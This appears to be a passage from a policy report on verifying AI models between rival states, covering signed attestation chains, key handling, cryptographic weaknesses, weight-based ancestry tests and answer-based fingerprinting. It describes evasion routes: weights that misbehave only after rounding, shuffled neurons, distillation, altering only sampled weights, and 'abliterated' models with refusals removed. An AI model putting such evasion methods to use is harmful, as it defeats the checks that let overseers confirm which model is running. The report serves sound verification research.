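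Even with an exact match, a developer can hide bad behaviour by preparing weights that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. An honest conversion will still produce the bad behaviour, and testers who examined only the original would miss it. This is another reason to convert a model before testing it and to sign the converted file.

### A proposed chain of claims

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for claims of this sort. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals can submit such drafts, and this one comes from a single author at a small British company, without the IETF's endorsement. Drafts expire within six months. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, was due to expire on 2 October, but Liu and Tsai cite a second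 version from 26 August, so Sharif renewed it in time.

The March draft describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any conversion to another number format, the deployment and each answer the model gives. Every record contains a digest of the one before it, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the training data. The conversion record contains digests of the old file, the new file and the conversion program, as well as the size of the error in each layer.

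Liu and Tsai find that this is not enough to repeat a conversion. The draft doesn't require a digest of the calibration file, and a digest of the program identifies the program but doesn't describe how to build an equivalent one on another machine. The limits on error also resemble the statistical check that failed to detect their altered word.

The record for each answer includes a digest of the weights that supposedly produced it, but the operator's own software fills in that digest. The draft has a field for hardware attestation. Without trustworthy hardware, the signed answers add little for a Verifier.

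### Keys between rival states

In commercial practice, each user decides whose signatures to trust. An agreement would have to settle this in advance by listing the accepted public keys and what each may be used to certify. A developer's key might be accepted for certifying a file's identity but not its test results. The states would also need their own way to confirm who holds each key. In Red Hat's example, Sigstore relies on a GitHub login, and China is unlikely to let an American company decide who can sign for a Chinese laboratory. The OpenSSF format already accepts private certificate systems and private copies of Sigstore, so agreeing on an alternative is mostly a diplomatic problem.

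Requiring both states to sign the same manifest is the simplest way to prevent either from approving a model alone. The signatures are stored in separate files, so neither state has to modify the other's. However, joint signing lets each state veto the other's new models, which it could do to slow a competitor down. Giving an international body a third key and requiring any two of the three signatures would weaken the veto, provided that both states trusted that body.

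The two states could share a log of everything they sign and each keep a full copy, so that neither could delete an entry without the other noticing. They probably wouldn't make the log public, because even if the digests revealed nothing, the dates and number of entries would show how often each country finished a new model.

Sharif's draft limits the damage from stolen keys by arranging them in three tiers. The root key lasts for years and is kept in tamper-resistant hardware. It signs the second tier, the keys used to certify models, which last for months. The keys in the third tier sign individual answers and last for days or weeks. A thief who steals a short-lived key can do harm only until somebody notices or the key expires, but a thief with the root key could forge the entire chain. Sharif suggests requiring several parties to take part in a ceremony before anyone can use the root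 key. Two states could go further and split the key between them.

These measures assume that the keyholder wants to keep the key safe. A state that signed a false declaration might claim that someone had stolen its key, and the Verifier would struggle to prove otherwise. An agreement could require states to report a theft within a fixed period, for example 24 hours, and treat every earlier entry in the log as binding. This would at least stop a state from first claiming theft after inspectors had found its declaration to be false.

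Revocation is harder between states than between companies. Under the draft, a provider removes a compromised key from its published list and posts a signed notice, and anyone who checks the list will reject the key. A data centre cut off from the internet won't see the notice. States would also need to revoke approvals when the key is secure but testers have found a dangerous ability in the model. If either state could do this alone, it could shut down its rival's data centres on a pretext, but if both had to agree, the Prover could refuse and keep the model running. Approvals that expire unless both sides renew them would favour caution, but they would also let the Verifier shut down the Prover's data centres by refusing to renew.

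### Replacing ageing algorithms

Signature algorithms become less secure as mathematicians find better attacks, and AI has sped this up. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two results on 1024-bit RSA, an outdated version of a widely used scheme. The Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) explains that RSA signers add fixed padding to the data to prevent forgery. DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers in California and France, showed that the padding gives no protection if an attacker controls about half of the block being signed. Their attack improves on the best earlier one by a factor of 1,600. The second result reduces the average work needed to break each additional key in a large batch by a factor of 30. Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more.

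An attack published in September is more relevant to the hardware that protects signing keys. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, it reduces the work needed to break unpadded RSA from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁵ operations for 1024-bit keys, and from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰ for 2048-bit keys. The researchers tried it on commercial security modules. But the attacker must first get the module to process billions of numbers the attacker has chosen, and a module that signs a few manifests a month could be set to reject that many requests.

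Newer signature schemes can fail too. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, had survived two years of expert review but had not been deployed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

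Sharif's draft specifies ECDSA P-256 for signing models, not 1024-bit RSA or HAWK, and Sigstore's tool also uses it by default. A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA P-256, and Sharif plans to add ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist such machines. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported that on November 30 Anthropic announced a finding that lowered its "long-term confidence" in two quantum-resistant standards. ML-DSA is one of them. Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* reported that independent reviewers concluded the new attack takes more computation than known attacks at the key sizes in use, and that they advised continuing the switch to quantum-resistant standards.

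For an agreement, the keys built into chips are a bigger worry than the keys that sign files, because a publisher can sign a file again in minutes. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). If a data centre's chips attest with an algorithm that has been broken, it might need new chips before a Verifier could trust it again. National timetables also differ. The NSA gave its advice shortly before a January 1 deadline for its new suite of algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), whereas British guidance gives large organisations until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography (Infosecurity Magazine, *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to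 Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

Two states could sign every manifest twice, with unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. When one scheme starts to look weak, they could re-sign the old manifests with its replacement. They would have to do this before anyone could forge the old signatures, because after that they could tell a genuine approval from 2027 from a forged one only if the shared log showed which had existed at the time.

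## Tracing a modified copy from its weights

A signature covers one exact file, so it won't match a copy in which even one weight has changed. A Verifier who can examine the weights of both models can still connect a modified copy to its source by comparing them, because most weights stay close to their old values after fine-tuning or rounding. Two models that developers trained separately have almost nothing in common weight by weight, even if they behave alike.

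### Shuffling the neurons

In their footnote on resemblance, Harack and colleagues cite statistical tests from Stanford, described in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The null hypothesis, the assumption the tests are meant to refute, is that two models are independent, meaning that their training began from separately drawn random weights. Two models count as independent even if both learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's answers.

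The test relies on a symmetry inside language models. Between its attention layers, a model has layers of thousands of units, often called neurons, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the file and its digest but not the model's answers. The starting weights are random, with no order of units more likely than another, and the usual training methods treat all units alike, so training was equally likely to produce the same model with its units in any other order.

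Suppose models A and B are independent. Shuffling A's units should then be as likely to bring A closer to B as to move it further away. But if B is a fine-tuned copy of A, the first unit in A still resembles the first unit in B, the second resembles the second, and so on, and a shuffle destroys the match. Zhu and colleagues measure the distance between the two sets of weights, then shuffle A's units many times and measure again after each shuffle. This gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close between independent models:

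p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as close to B as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The test used 99 shuffles, so the lowest p-value it can give is (1 + 0)/(1 + 99) = 0.01, when no shuffled copy comes as close as the original. At that threshold, one in every hundred unrelated pairs would raise a false alarm, which is far too many for accusations between states. Reducing the rate to one in a million would take at least 999,999 shuffles, each followed by a new comparison of billions of weights.

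A faster version needs no shuffling. It matches each unit in A to the most similar unit in B, using each unit only once. If B is a copy, the units pair up in their original order. If the models are independent, the order is random, and even a layer of only ten units would match the original order by chance about once in 3.6 million times. A standard formula converts the agreement in order into a p-value for each layer. Zhu and colleagues then combine the layers by adding −2 ln p for each, a sum with a known distribution when the models are independent.

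The tests were tried on 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. Six were trained from scratch and the rest were fine-tuned from those six. The 21 models form 210 pairs, and the tests identified all 69 related pairs. When Llama 2 was compared with its descendants, the shuffling test gave 0.01, and the faster test gave values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for a computer's usual number format. When Llama 2 was compared with four models of separate origin, the values ranged from 0.16 to 0.98. One of the descendants, Llemma, had been trained further on 750 billion pieces of text, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The faster test also showed that the Mistral model leaked in January 2024 was related to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

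Similar training did not cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual among that many.

Someone can easily defeat these first tests by copying a model and shuffling its units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust test around a feature of Llama-style models. Each unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and the model multiplies their results. Anyone who moves a unit's gate weights apparently has to move its up weights to the same place, or the model's answers will change. The robust test runs both models on the same text and pairs the units of one with the units of the other twice, once by their gate results and once by their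 up results. The two pairings agree if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, but not if the models are independent.

The test gains this robustness by giving up a mathematical guarantee. Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that a cheat can't move the two sets of weights separately, and they don't claim that the output is a true p-value. But it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs, and it was practically zero for every related pair. They also replaced a single layer of a Llama 2 descendant with one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original, and repeated this separately for each of the 32 layers. The test still found the relationship every time. However, a state with a strong reason to cheat could replace all the layers at once.

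### Numbers that survive reordering and fine-tuning

In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) look for numbers that change only slightly under fine-tuning and stay exactly the same when a cheat rearranges the weights.

A layer's weights form matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Swapping its rows would completely change a digest of the file, but it only rotates the ellipse by 90 degrees. The axes keep their lengths, so the singular values are still 3 and 1.

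Fine-tuning adds a small matrix of changes to the original weight matrix. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value moves by more than the largest singular value of the added matrix. If that largest value is 0.01, the 3 in the example can end up anywhere from 2.99 to 3.01.

SELF uses the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, which a model's attention layers use to decide which earlier pieces of text matter for the current one. A cheat can disguise them in two ways without changing the model's answers. One is to reorder the rows of both matrices with the same permutation P. The other is to multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix C and W_K by a second matrix that cancels the effect of C. SELF multiplies W_Q and W_K together in two ways, each chosen to protect one kind of number:

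- W_Q W_Kᵀ becomes P(W_Q W_Kᵀ)Pᵀ, which has the same singular values.
- W_Qᵀ W_K becomes Cᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)C⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the directions that it doesn't turn.

Eigenvalues are less stable than singular values under fine-tuning. The estimated limit on how far an eigenvalue can move includes an extra factor, which averaged between 21 and 35 in each of Llama 2's first eight layers and reached 931 for one eigenvalue. In the two fine-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues measured, the eigenvalues moved much less than these limits.

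The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in all. To compare two models, SELF rescales the numbers and adds up the differences. These are some of the distances from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B:

| Model compared with Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| The same model rounded to 8 bits per weight | 0.004 |
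| Alibaba's version for following instructions | 0.633 |
| Alibaba's version for mathematics | 13.2 |
| Alibaba's version for programming | 21.0 |
| Mistral 7B, an unrelated model | 44.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, an unrelated model | 57.4 |

Zhang and colleagues treat any distance below 24 as evidence of a relationship. The margin is narrower than it looks in the table, because a heavily pruned descendant of Llama 2 scored 23.3 and the closest unrelated pair, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, scored 34.5. On LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF classified 99.6 percent of pairs correctly. That figure is probably a little high, because Zhang and colleagues chose 24 partly because it gave the best result on LeafBench. However, thresholds from 22 to 26 all gave more than 99 percent.

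The method's developers also tried to defeat it. They trained a copy of Llama 2 to change its fingerprint, but this ruined the copy's ability to predict text before its fingerprint reached a distance of 17 from the original's. When they tried to make the copy's fingerprint match Qwen's instead, it ended up about 6 from Llama 2's and 53 from Qwen's, and the copy was useless as a language model. However, these attacks used ordinary fine-tuning on a small scale, and a state could spend far more on looking for a way to change the fingerprint without damaging the model.

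### Parents, siblings and merged models

A match shows that two models share something, but not which came first. Zhu and colleagues' method can't distinguish a parent and its child from two children of the same parent. SELF can't either, because the distance it measures from model A to model B is the same as the distance from B to A.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) gets around this by using a third model from the same family. When developers fine-tune the same parent for different purposes, the weights tend to change in nearly unrelated directions. If the parent and two children are drawn as the corners of a triangle, the angle at the parent is therefore close to 90 degrees. The angle at each child is only about 45 degrees if both have moved equally far from the parent, so the parent is the model at the widest angle. The method needs a suitable third model, which a Verifier may lack if the Prover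 has made only one secret copy.

If two states had each published dated digests of their models as they finished them, the earlier entry would usually show which state had copied the other. The dates could also help expose a false accusation by a state that had stolen a rival's model, fine-tuned it and presented the result as the original.

The ancestor that two models share may be just a set of random starting weights rather than a trained model. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, trained four small models from two sets of random starting weights on two sets of data. Models that shared starting weights matched, but models that shared only data did not. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) likewise found that training doesn't erase the trace of the random starting weights. A Prover could exploit this by training a forbidden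 model from the same starting weights as an approved one, and a Verifier might mistake the forbidden model for a harmless fine-tuned version of the approved one.

A merged model has several parents, and its weights can reveal how much each contributed. Merging is close to a weighted average, so a Verifier who has the candidate parents can solve for the weighting that best reproduces the merged model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) did this for Monarch-7B and recovered proportions of 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent, where the model's maker had published 36, 34 and 30 percent. When the candidate list omitted another model's true parent, the method divided that parent's share among more distant ancestors, so the result depends on having the true parents on the list. Very small contributions can also go undetected. SELF failed to link one merged model to TinyLlama because the model contained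 so little of TinyLlama's weights.

### A vendor's test on NVIDIA's Nemotron

In 2026 the network equipment company Cisco tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed the model. The test used NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which are built on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and others on NVIDIA's own models. NVIDIA publishes which is which, so the correct answers were already public. Cisco was testing its own product, the Model Provenance Kit, which compares weights. Cisco's collaborator, VAIL, used a separate tool that compares how models behave.

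Qwen models made up 12.0 percent of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue but 20.9 percent of the nearest neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotron models, 1.74 times their share of the catalogue. In VAIL's catalogue of 1,159 models, the figures were 14.9 and 28.1 percent, a ratio of 1.89. In both tools, the Qwen-based models had the most Qwen neighbours, followed by the NVIDIA-based and then the Llama-based ones, as expected. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented descent from Qwen weights, did not show the same consistent excess of Qwen neighbours.

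The result is real but weak, because nearly four-fifths of the neighbours in Cisco's catalogue were not Qwen models. The pattern shows only across a group of models, but a Verifier would need a verdict on a single model. Cisco cautions, "Similarity is evidence, not causal proof." Zhu and colleagues have much stronger results because they test a specific pair of models against a precise null hypothesis.

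Independent work on Nemotron is limited. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, found nearly identical patterns in the weights of a 70-billion-weight Nemotron model and its documented parent, Llama 3.1. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which compares only models' answers, found that another Llama-based Nemotron looked closer to Qwen than to any Llama model. Heavy retraining can apparently hide a model's family from tests that use only its answers.

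### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Yoon and colleagues, who publish as HonestAGI, used the same method to accuse the Chinese company Huawei of copying. Huawei released its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On July 4, HonestAGI posted an analysis alleging that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means copying an ordinary model's weights into a larger model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, then training that model further.

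The method reduces each attention matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its weights, which measures how widely they vary. Plotting that number layer by layer gives four curves for each model, one for each type of attention matrix. Yoon and colleagues found that Pangu's curves correlated with Qwen's at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Correlations for most pairs among the 12 models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they also examined a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models and found strong similarities.

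Further evidence came from Huawei's published code files, which contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on July 5. It said it had developed and trained the model independently and had not continued training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab also called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code, as Yicai Global reported, and said it followed the licences. That would explain the copyright notice, which shows the source of some code but not of the weights. Someone later deleted HonestAGI's analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy was still available.

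The correlation of 0.927 is suspicious but not conclusive. Unlike a p-value, it doesn't measure how often independent models would match this closely. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the method reduces its 14 billion weights to 192 numbers. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so these numbers provide fewer than 192 independent pieces of evidence. Models within the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9, which suggests that similar training methods could explain some of the resemblance. However, Zhang and Goldstein report that the method was 99.6 percent accurate on LeafBench. They included Pangu in their comparisons and listed it among models "of unclear origin".

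Bin Adil and Aamir complain that the dispute was argued in the press, with no neutral party able to repeat the analysis. They propose an open tool that shows the usual range for unrelated models next to every score. In a test on real models, it identified the right parent for all 13 descendants and found no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, although they warn that the sample is small. Two states would also need to agree on the test, the threshold and the laboratory before any dispute arose. Otherwise the accused state could always challenge the method, as shown by the Huawei case, where people argued over one correlation even though the company had published its model's weights.

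### What ancestry proves

Evidence of ancestry can't extend a model's approval to its descendants, which need their own tests and digests. Zhang and colleagues tested an "abliterated" version of Qwen2.5-7B, altered so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Its distance from the original is 0.6330, the same as that of Alibaba's official instruction-following version, probably because abliteration usually changes other weights and leaves the query and key matrices alone. Even a fingerprint that covered every weight would show only how much the weights had changed, not whether the model had become more dangerous.

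Ancestry is more useful for enforcing a ban. Flipping one bit gets a prohibited model past a digest check but doesn't hide it from Zhu and colleagues' tests or SELF. Negotiators would still have to decide how much ancestry counts, because a ban on every descendant could cover a model retrained until it lost the dangerous ability, or a merged model with only a few percent of the prohibited weights.

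A developer can get around such a ban by distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. If the new model starts from its own random weights, it inherits none of the existing model's weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) ran their weight test on distilled models, and it scored them as unrelated to the models they imitated. That result is correct, because the test looks for inherited weights, but a Verifier relying on it would miss a dangerous ability copied through distillation.

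Many distilled models have mixed origins. The Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers from its much larger R1. SELF gives one of them a distance of 3.4 from the Qwen model that supplied its weights, but it cannot connect that model to R1. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama 2 and also learned from the outputs of two other models. SELF gives it a distance of 0.4 from Llama 2, but 56.5 and 44.6 from the other two, well above the threshold.

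Distilling a large model from scratch takes a new training run, which is much more work than flipping a bit or fine-tuning a copy. If an agreement also included monitoring of training on governed hardware, that monitoring might detect the run. It would have to catch distillation, since the weight tests would block only the easier route of modifying a copy.

All of these tests require access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trusted third party can temporarily examine both models, which is plausible under a court order but harder to arrange between rival states. If the neutral data centre in the Oxford Martin scheme existed, it could run the comparison and release only the result. It would also have to hash the files it compared and match the hashes to the models running elsewhere, since a Prover could otherwise submit a harmless model for the test.

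The facility might not need to read every weight. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, at most about 2 percent. But it always reads the same positions, which anyone can work out from its public code, so a cheat could try to alter only those weights. A Verifier would want to choose new positions at random for each inspection, after the Prover had committed to the file.

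A very small p-value is strong evidence that a match isn't a coincidence, but a high one shows only that the test found no relationship. Bin Adil and Aamir say that their tool can't handle an opponent willing to retrain a model on a large scale, and a state hiding a prohibited model might be willing to do that.

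## Recognising a model from its answers

A Prover who refuses to show its weights may still let outsiders question its models. Many companies already sell this access to the public. A Verifier with only this access can look for quirks in the answers, because copies of a model tend to share quirks and fine-tuning usually leaves many of them in place.

In most tests of this kind, the tester records a known reference model's answers to a set of questions, puts the same questions to the suspect model, and counts how often the answers match. If the score passes a threshold, the tester treats the two models as related. To choose the threshold, the tester also needs scores from models unrelated to the reference, because language models learn from similar text and often give the same answers even when they are unrelated.

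Some services return only text. Others also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next pieces of text, so the tester learns more from each question.

### Three hundred pairs of words

Ordinary questions are poor tests for identifying a model, because most good models give the same answer to an easy question and a little fine-tuning can change the answer to a vague one. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents LLMPrint, a method that constructs artificial questions.

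Each question concerns two words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog". It opens with a request to output a random word and ends with 20 pieces of meaningless text. A search program keeps changing those pieces until the reference model meets two conditions. "Cat" must be only slightly likelier than "dog", because there is no particular reason for an unrelated model to share such a slight preference. "Cat" must also be at least as likely as all words outside the pair combined, so that a small change to the weights doesn't make the model answer with a third word. The gap between "cat" and "dog" must not be too small, however, because fine-tuning can then easily reverse the preference.

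The answers to 300 such questions form a string of 300 bits, and the score is the share of the suspect model's bits that match the reference model's. If the service returns probabilities, the tester asks each question once. If it returns only text, the tester asks each question 100 times and notes which word comes up more often. Those 30,000 queries took 28 minutes on one graphics chip, compared with 14 seconds for the version with probabilities. Constructing the questions for an 8-billion-weight model took about 60 hours on the same chip.

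Hu and colleagues set the threshold at μ + 1.64σ, where μ is the average score of 13 unrelated models and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. With an average of 40 percent and a standard deviation of 6 points, for example, the threshold would be about 50 percent. If the scores of unrelated models follow a bell curve, 5 percent of those models will still score above the threshold.

The main experiment tested LLMPrint on 693 suspect models, each a modified version of one of five reference models. Developers had trained 463 of the suspects further and rounded the weights of the other 230 to smaller number formats. Using text alone, LLMPrint recognised 87 to 96 percent of the further-trained models and 81 to 98 percent of the rounded ones, depending on the reference model. The false-alarm rate was usually zero and never above 1.5 percent. In a separate test, LLMPrint recognised 64 of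 70 merged models that contained Llama 3.

These are good results, but the false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks. For Llama 3, LLMPrint raised no false alarms among 373 further-trained suspects, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8 percent. All 373 descend from four other models, so they amount to far fewer than 373 independent trials. The rate also depends on the settings, rising to 9.3 percent for Llama 3 when Hu and colleagues asked each question 200 times instead of 100.

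They attribute most of the missed descendants to damage from the later training. The missed Mistral descendants scored about 20 points lower than Mistral on a standard general-knowledge exam. But the missed DeepSeek descendants had lost only about 5 points, so the test can miss a model that remains nearly as capable as the original.

### Shared mistakes

Scholars who trace the history of a manuscript look for copying errors, because two copies with the same unusual error probably share a source. They call the resulting family tree a stemma. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models.

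One method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam and keeps those that the reference model gets wrong, since any good model may get the others right. The wrong answer also has to stay the same when the options are reordered, and unrelated models must rarely choose it. The 40 best questions, each asked with its options in four orders, give 160 answers to compare.

One demonstration used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the reference model. Its instruction-following version matched the reference's answers on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the instruction-following version matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

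Zhang and colleagues then compared Stemma with LLMPrint and three other methods. Model Provenance Testing checks whether two models continue 5,000 sentences with the same next piece of text. ZeroPrint measures how answers shift when a few words of the question change. LLMmap uses a neural network to recognise a model's style from its answers to eight fixed questions. The comparison covered 56 public models in seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The table shows the share of related pairs that each method detected with false alarms on at most 1 percent of the unrelated pairs.

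| Method | Each model queried in its usual format | All models queried with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Model Provenance Testing | 19.4% | 81.6% |
| ZeroPrint | 19.4% | 13.3% |
| LLMmap | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| LLMPrint | 7.1% | 8.2% |

The two columns differ because software for chat models wraps each question in extra text, and some of the models in the comparison expect plain text. The extra text reduced the detection rate of Model Provenance Testing from 82 to 19 percent. A Verifier who queries a service from outside may not know what text the operator adds.

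LLMPrint's poor result is partly due to the way Zhang and colleagues ran it. They estimated that the full version would take more than 240 days of computation on one chip, so they used 100 questions instead of 300 and stopped the search after 200 steps instead of 1,000. They also applied the 1 percent limit to the pooled scores of all 14 reference models, whereas Hu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each. However, Hu and colleagues still had a detection rate of 91 percent on Llama 3 when they stopped at 200 steps, so the shorter search probably explains little of the gap. The rest may come from the choice of models, and it is unknown how well the full version would have done.

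Stemma's designers ran this comparison themselves, and new methods keep appearing. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that, on the LeafBench benchmark, its method beat earlier ones that need no training. The method changes each question slightly and compares how the two models' answers change. Tests that can read the weights still have an advantage. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three methods with access to the models' internals identified all 48 modified models, while two planted fingerprints, which need only queries, succeeded 52 and 58 percent of the time.

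### What counts as the same model

LLMPrint and Stemma test whether two models share an ancestor, so they should report a match even after somebody has fine-tuned a copy or rounded its weights. A Verifier checking an approved model needs a stricter test. Depending on the agreement, the Verifier may need to check only that the weights are the same, or also that the operator's instructions and settings are.

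| Change to an approved model | Same ancestor | Same weights | Same weights, instructions and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | No | No |
| Rounding to a smaller number format | Yes | No | No |
| New standing instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

In *AuthPrint* (August 2025), Yao and Juarez proposed a test to catch a company that passes an audit with one model and then serves customers with a cheaper one. They compare this with earlier cheating in other industries, citing the US government's case against Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

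AuthPrint works on models that generate images and requires a verifier whom everyone trusts. While certifying a model, the verifier asks it for many images and secretly picks some pixel positions, for example 32. The verifier then trains a neural network to predict the values of those pixels from the whole image. Because the network compresses the image, it has to rely on regularities in how the certified model's pixels fit together. Images from another model have slightly different regularities, which makes the predictions worse. After certification, anyone can submit an image, and the verifier reports whether the prediction error is small enough for the image to be accepted as the certified model's.

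Yao and Juarez set the threshold so that 95 percent of genuine images pass. On StyleGAN2, a model that generates faces, the test rejected every image from four other versions with the same design but different training data or training methods.

Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a written description, was harder to verify. The certified model was version 2.1, and the substitutes were five older versions. When every image came from the same detailed description of a Japanese café, fewer than 5 percent of the substitutes' images passed. With a varied set of descriptions, more than 80 percent passed. Yao and Juarez point out that some businesses use the same few descriptions repeatedly, such as for product photos, but a general-purpose service doesn't. The test also often accepted images from a copy of StyleGAN2 whose weights had been rounded to six bits, even though those images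 were measurably worse. A Verifier would have to judge a service on many images, because the test rejects one genuine image in 20.

Instructions and settings matter because they can change how safely a model behaves. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for regulators, who care about the model as people use it. Richardeau works at PEReN, a French government office that provides technical expertise to digital regulators. The paper shows that LLMmap usually identifies an abliterated model, one whose refusals have been removed, as the original. This result is correct for a copyright dispute but would mislead a safety inspector.

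FLIPS prompts a model to write a random sequence using only two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at this. At most steps, one word is more than twice as likely as the other, so the sequence follows a hidden pattern. The pattern depends on the model's weights, its instructions and its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. FLIPS turns each sequence into 57 statistics, many of them from a standard set of tests for random-number generators. A classifier then compares these statistics with those of known configurations.

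Richardeau and colleagues tested FLIPS on 237 configurations of 25 models. They varied the temperature, the instructions and the number format, and included five abliterated models. With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the right configuration 77 percent of the time, while a version of LLMmap adapted to the same task never exceeded 33 percent. FLIPS almost always recognised the underlying model, and most of its errors came from confusing different instructions or number formats. A Verifier that has a declaration has an easier task, because it needs to check only one configuration instead of choosing among 237.

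The test is much worse at detecting configurations missing from its reference set, which is the ability a Verifier looking for undeclared changes most needs. When Richardeau and colleagues left a tenth of the configurations out of the set, FLIPS flagged 41 percent of the samples from those configurations, and only 23 percent of its flags were correct. At those rates, if 96 of 1,000 checks involved unknown configurations, the test would raise about 170 flags. About 40 of those would be correct, and the test would miss about 56 of the unknown configurations. Most of the omitted configurations differed from one in the set in a single respect, such as the instructions.

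None of these tests can show that two sets of weights are identical bit for bit, because a trivial change may leave every answer the same. A Verifier who can use the known weights can check more strictly by recomputing the answers.

### Many candidates, few violations

The tests so far compare a suspect model with one reference model at a time. A Verifier with a list of prohibited models would compare the suspect model with every model on the list, and each comparison could produce a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent per comparison and the errors are independent, a model compared with 50 prohibited models and unrelated to any of them has about a 40 percent chance of matching at least one.

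Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, deal with this by judging all the candidates together. They give the suspect and every candidate the same unfinished sentences and measure how far each candidate's continuations are from the suspect's. To test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times, separately for each sentence, and see how close the closest one comes each time. If the shuffled data rarely produce so close a match, they add the candidate to the set of possible sources and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when the closest remaining candidate fails the test, so the set can be empty.

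The method guarantees mathematically that, given enough sentences, the set will contain all the suspect's true sources with a probability of at least 95 percent, or whatever level the tester chooses. Qiu and colleagues tried it on 455 public models, nearly all with no more than 3 billion weights. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both 96 percent of the time and had 2.1 members on average. They used about 100,000 sentences. Between 15,000 and 70,000 would have been enough, depending on the case, but even 15,000 is a lot of queries to send to a rival's service.

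The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the proof defines the true sources as the candidates that behave most like the suspect. If an unrelated model were closer to the suspect than the real parent, it would count as the source. The proof also assumes that all the true sources are equally close, but in the experiments a model resembled its grandparent less than its parent. Finally, the guarantee limits the chance of leaving out a true source, but not of including a model that is not a source alongside it.

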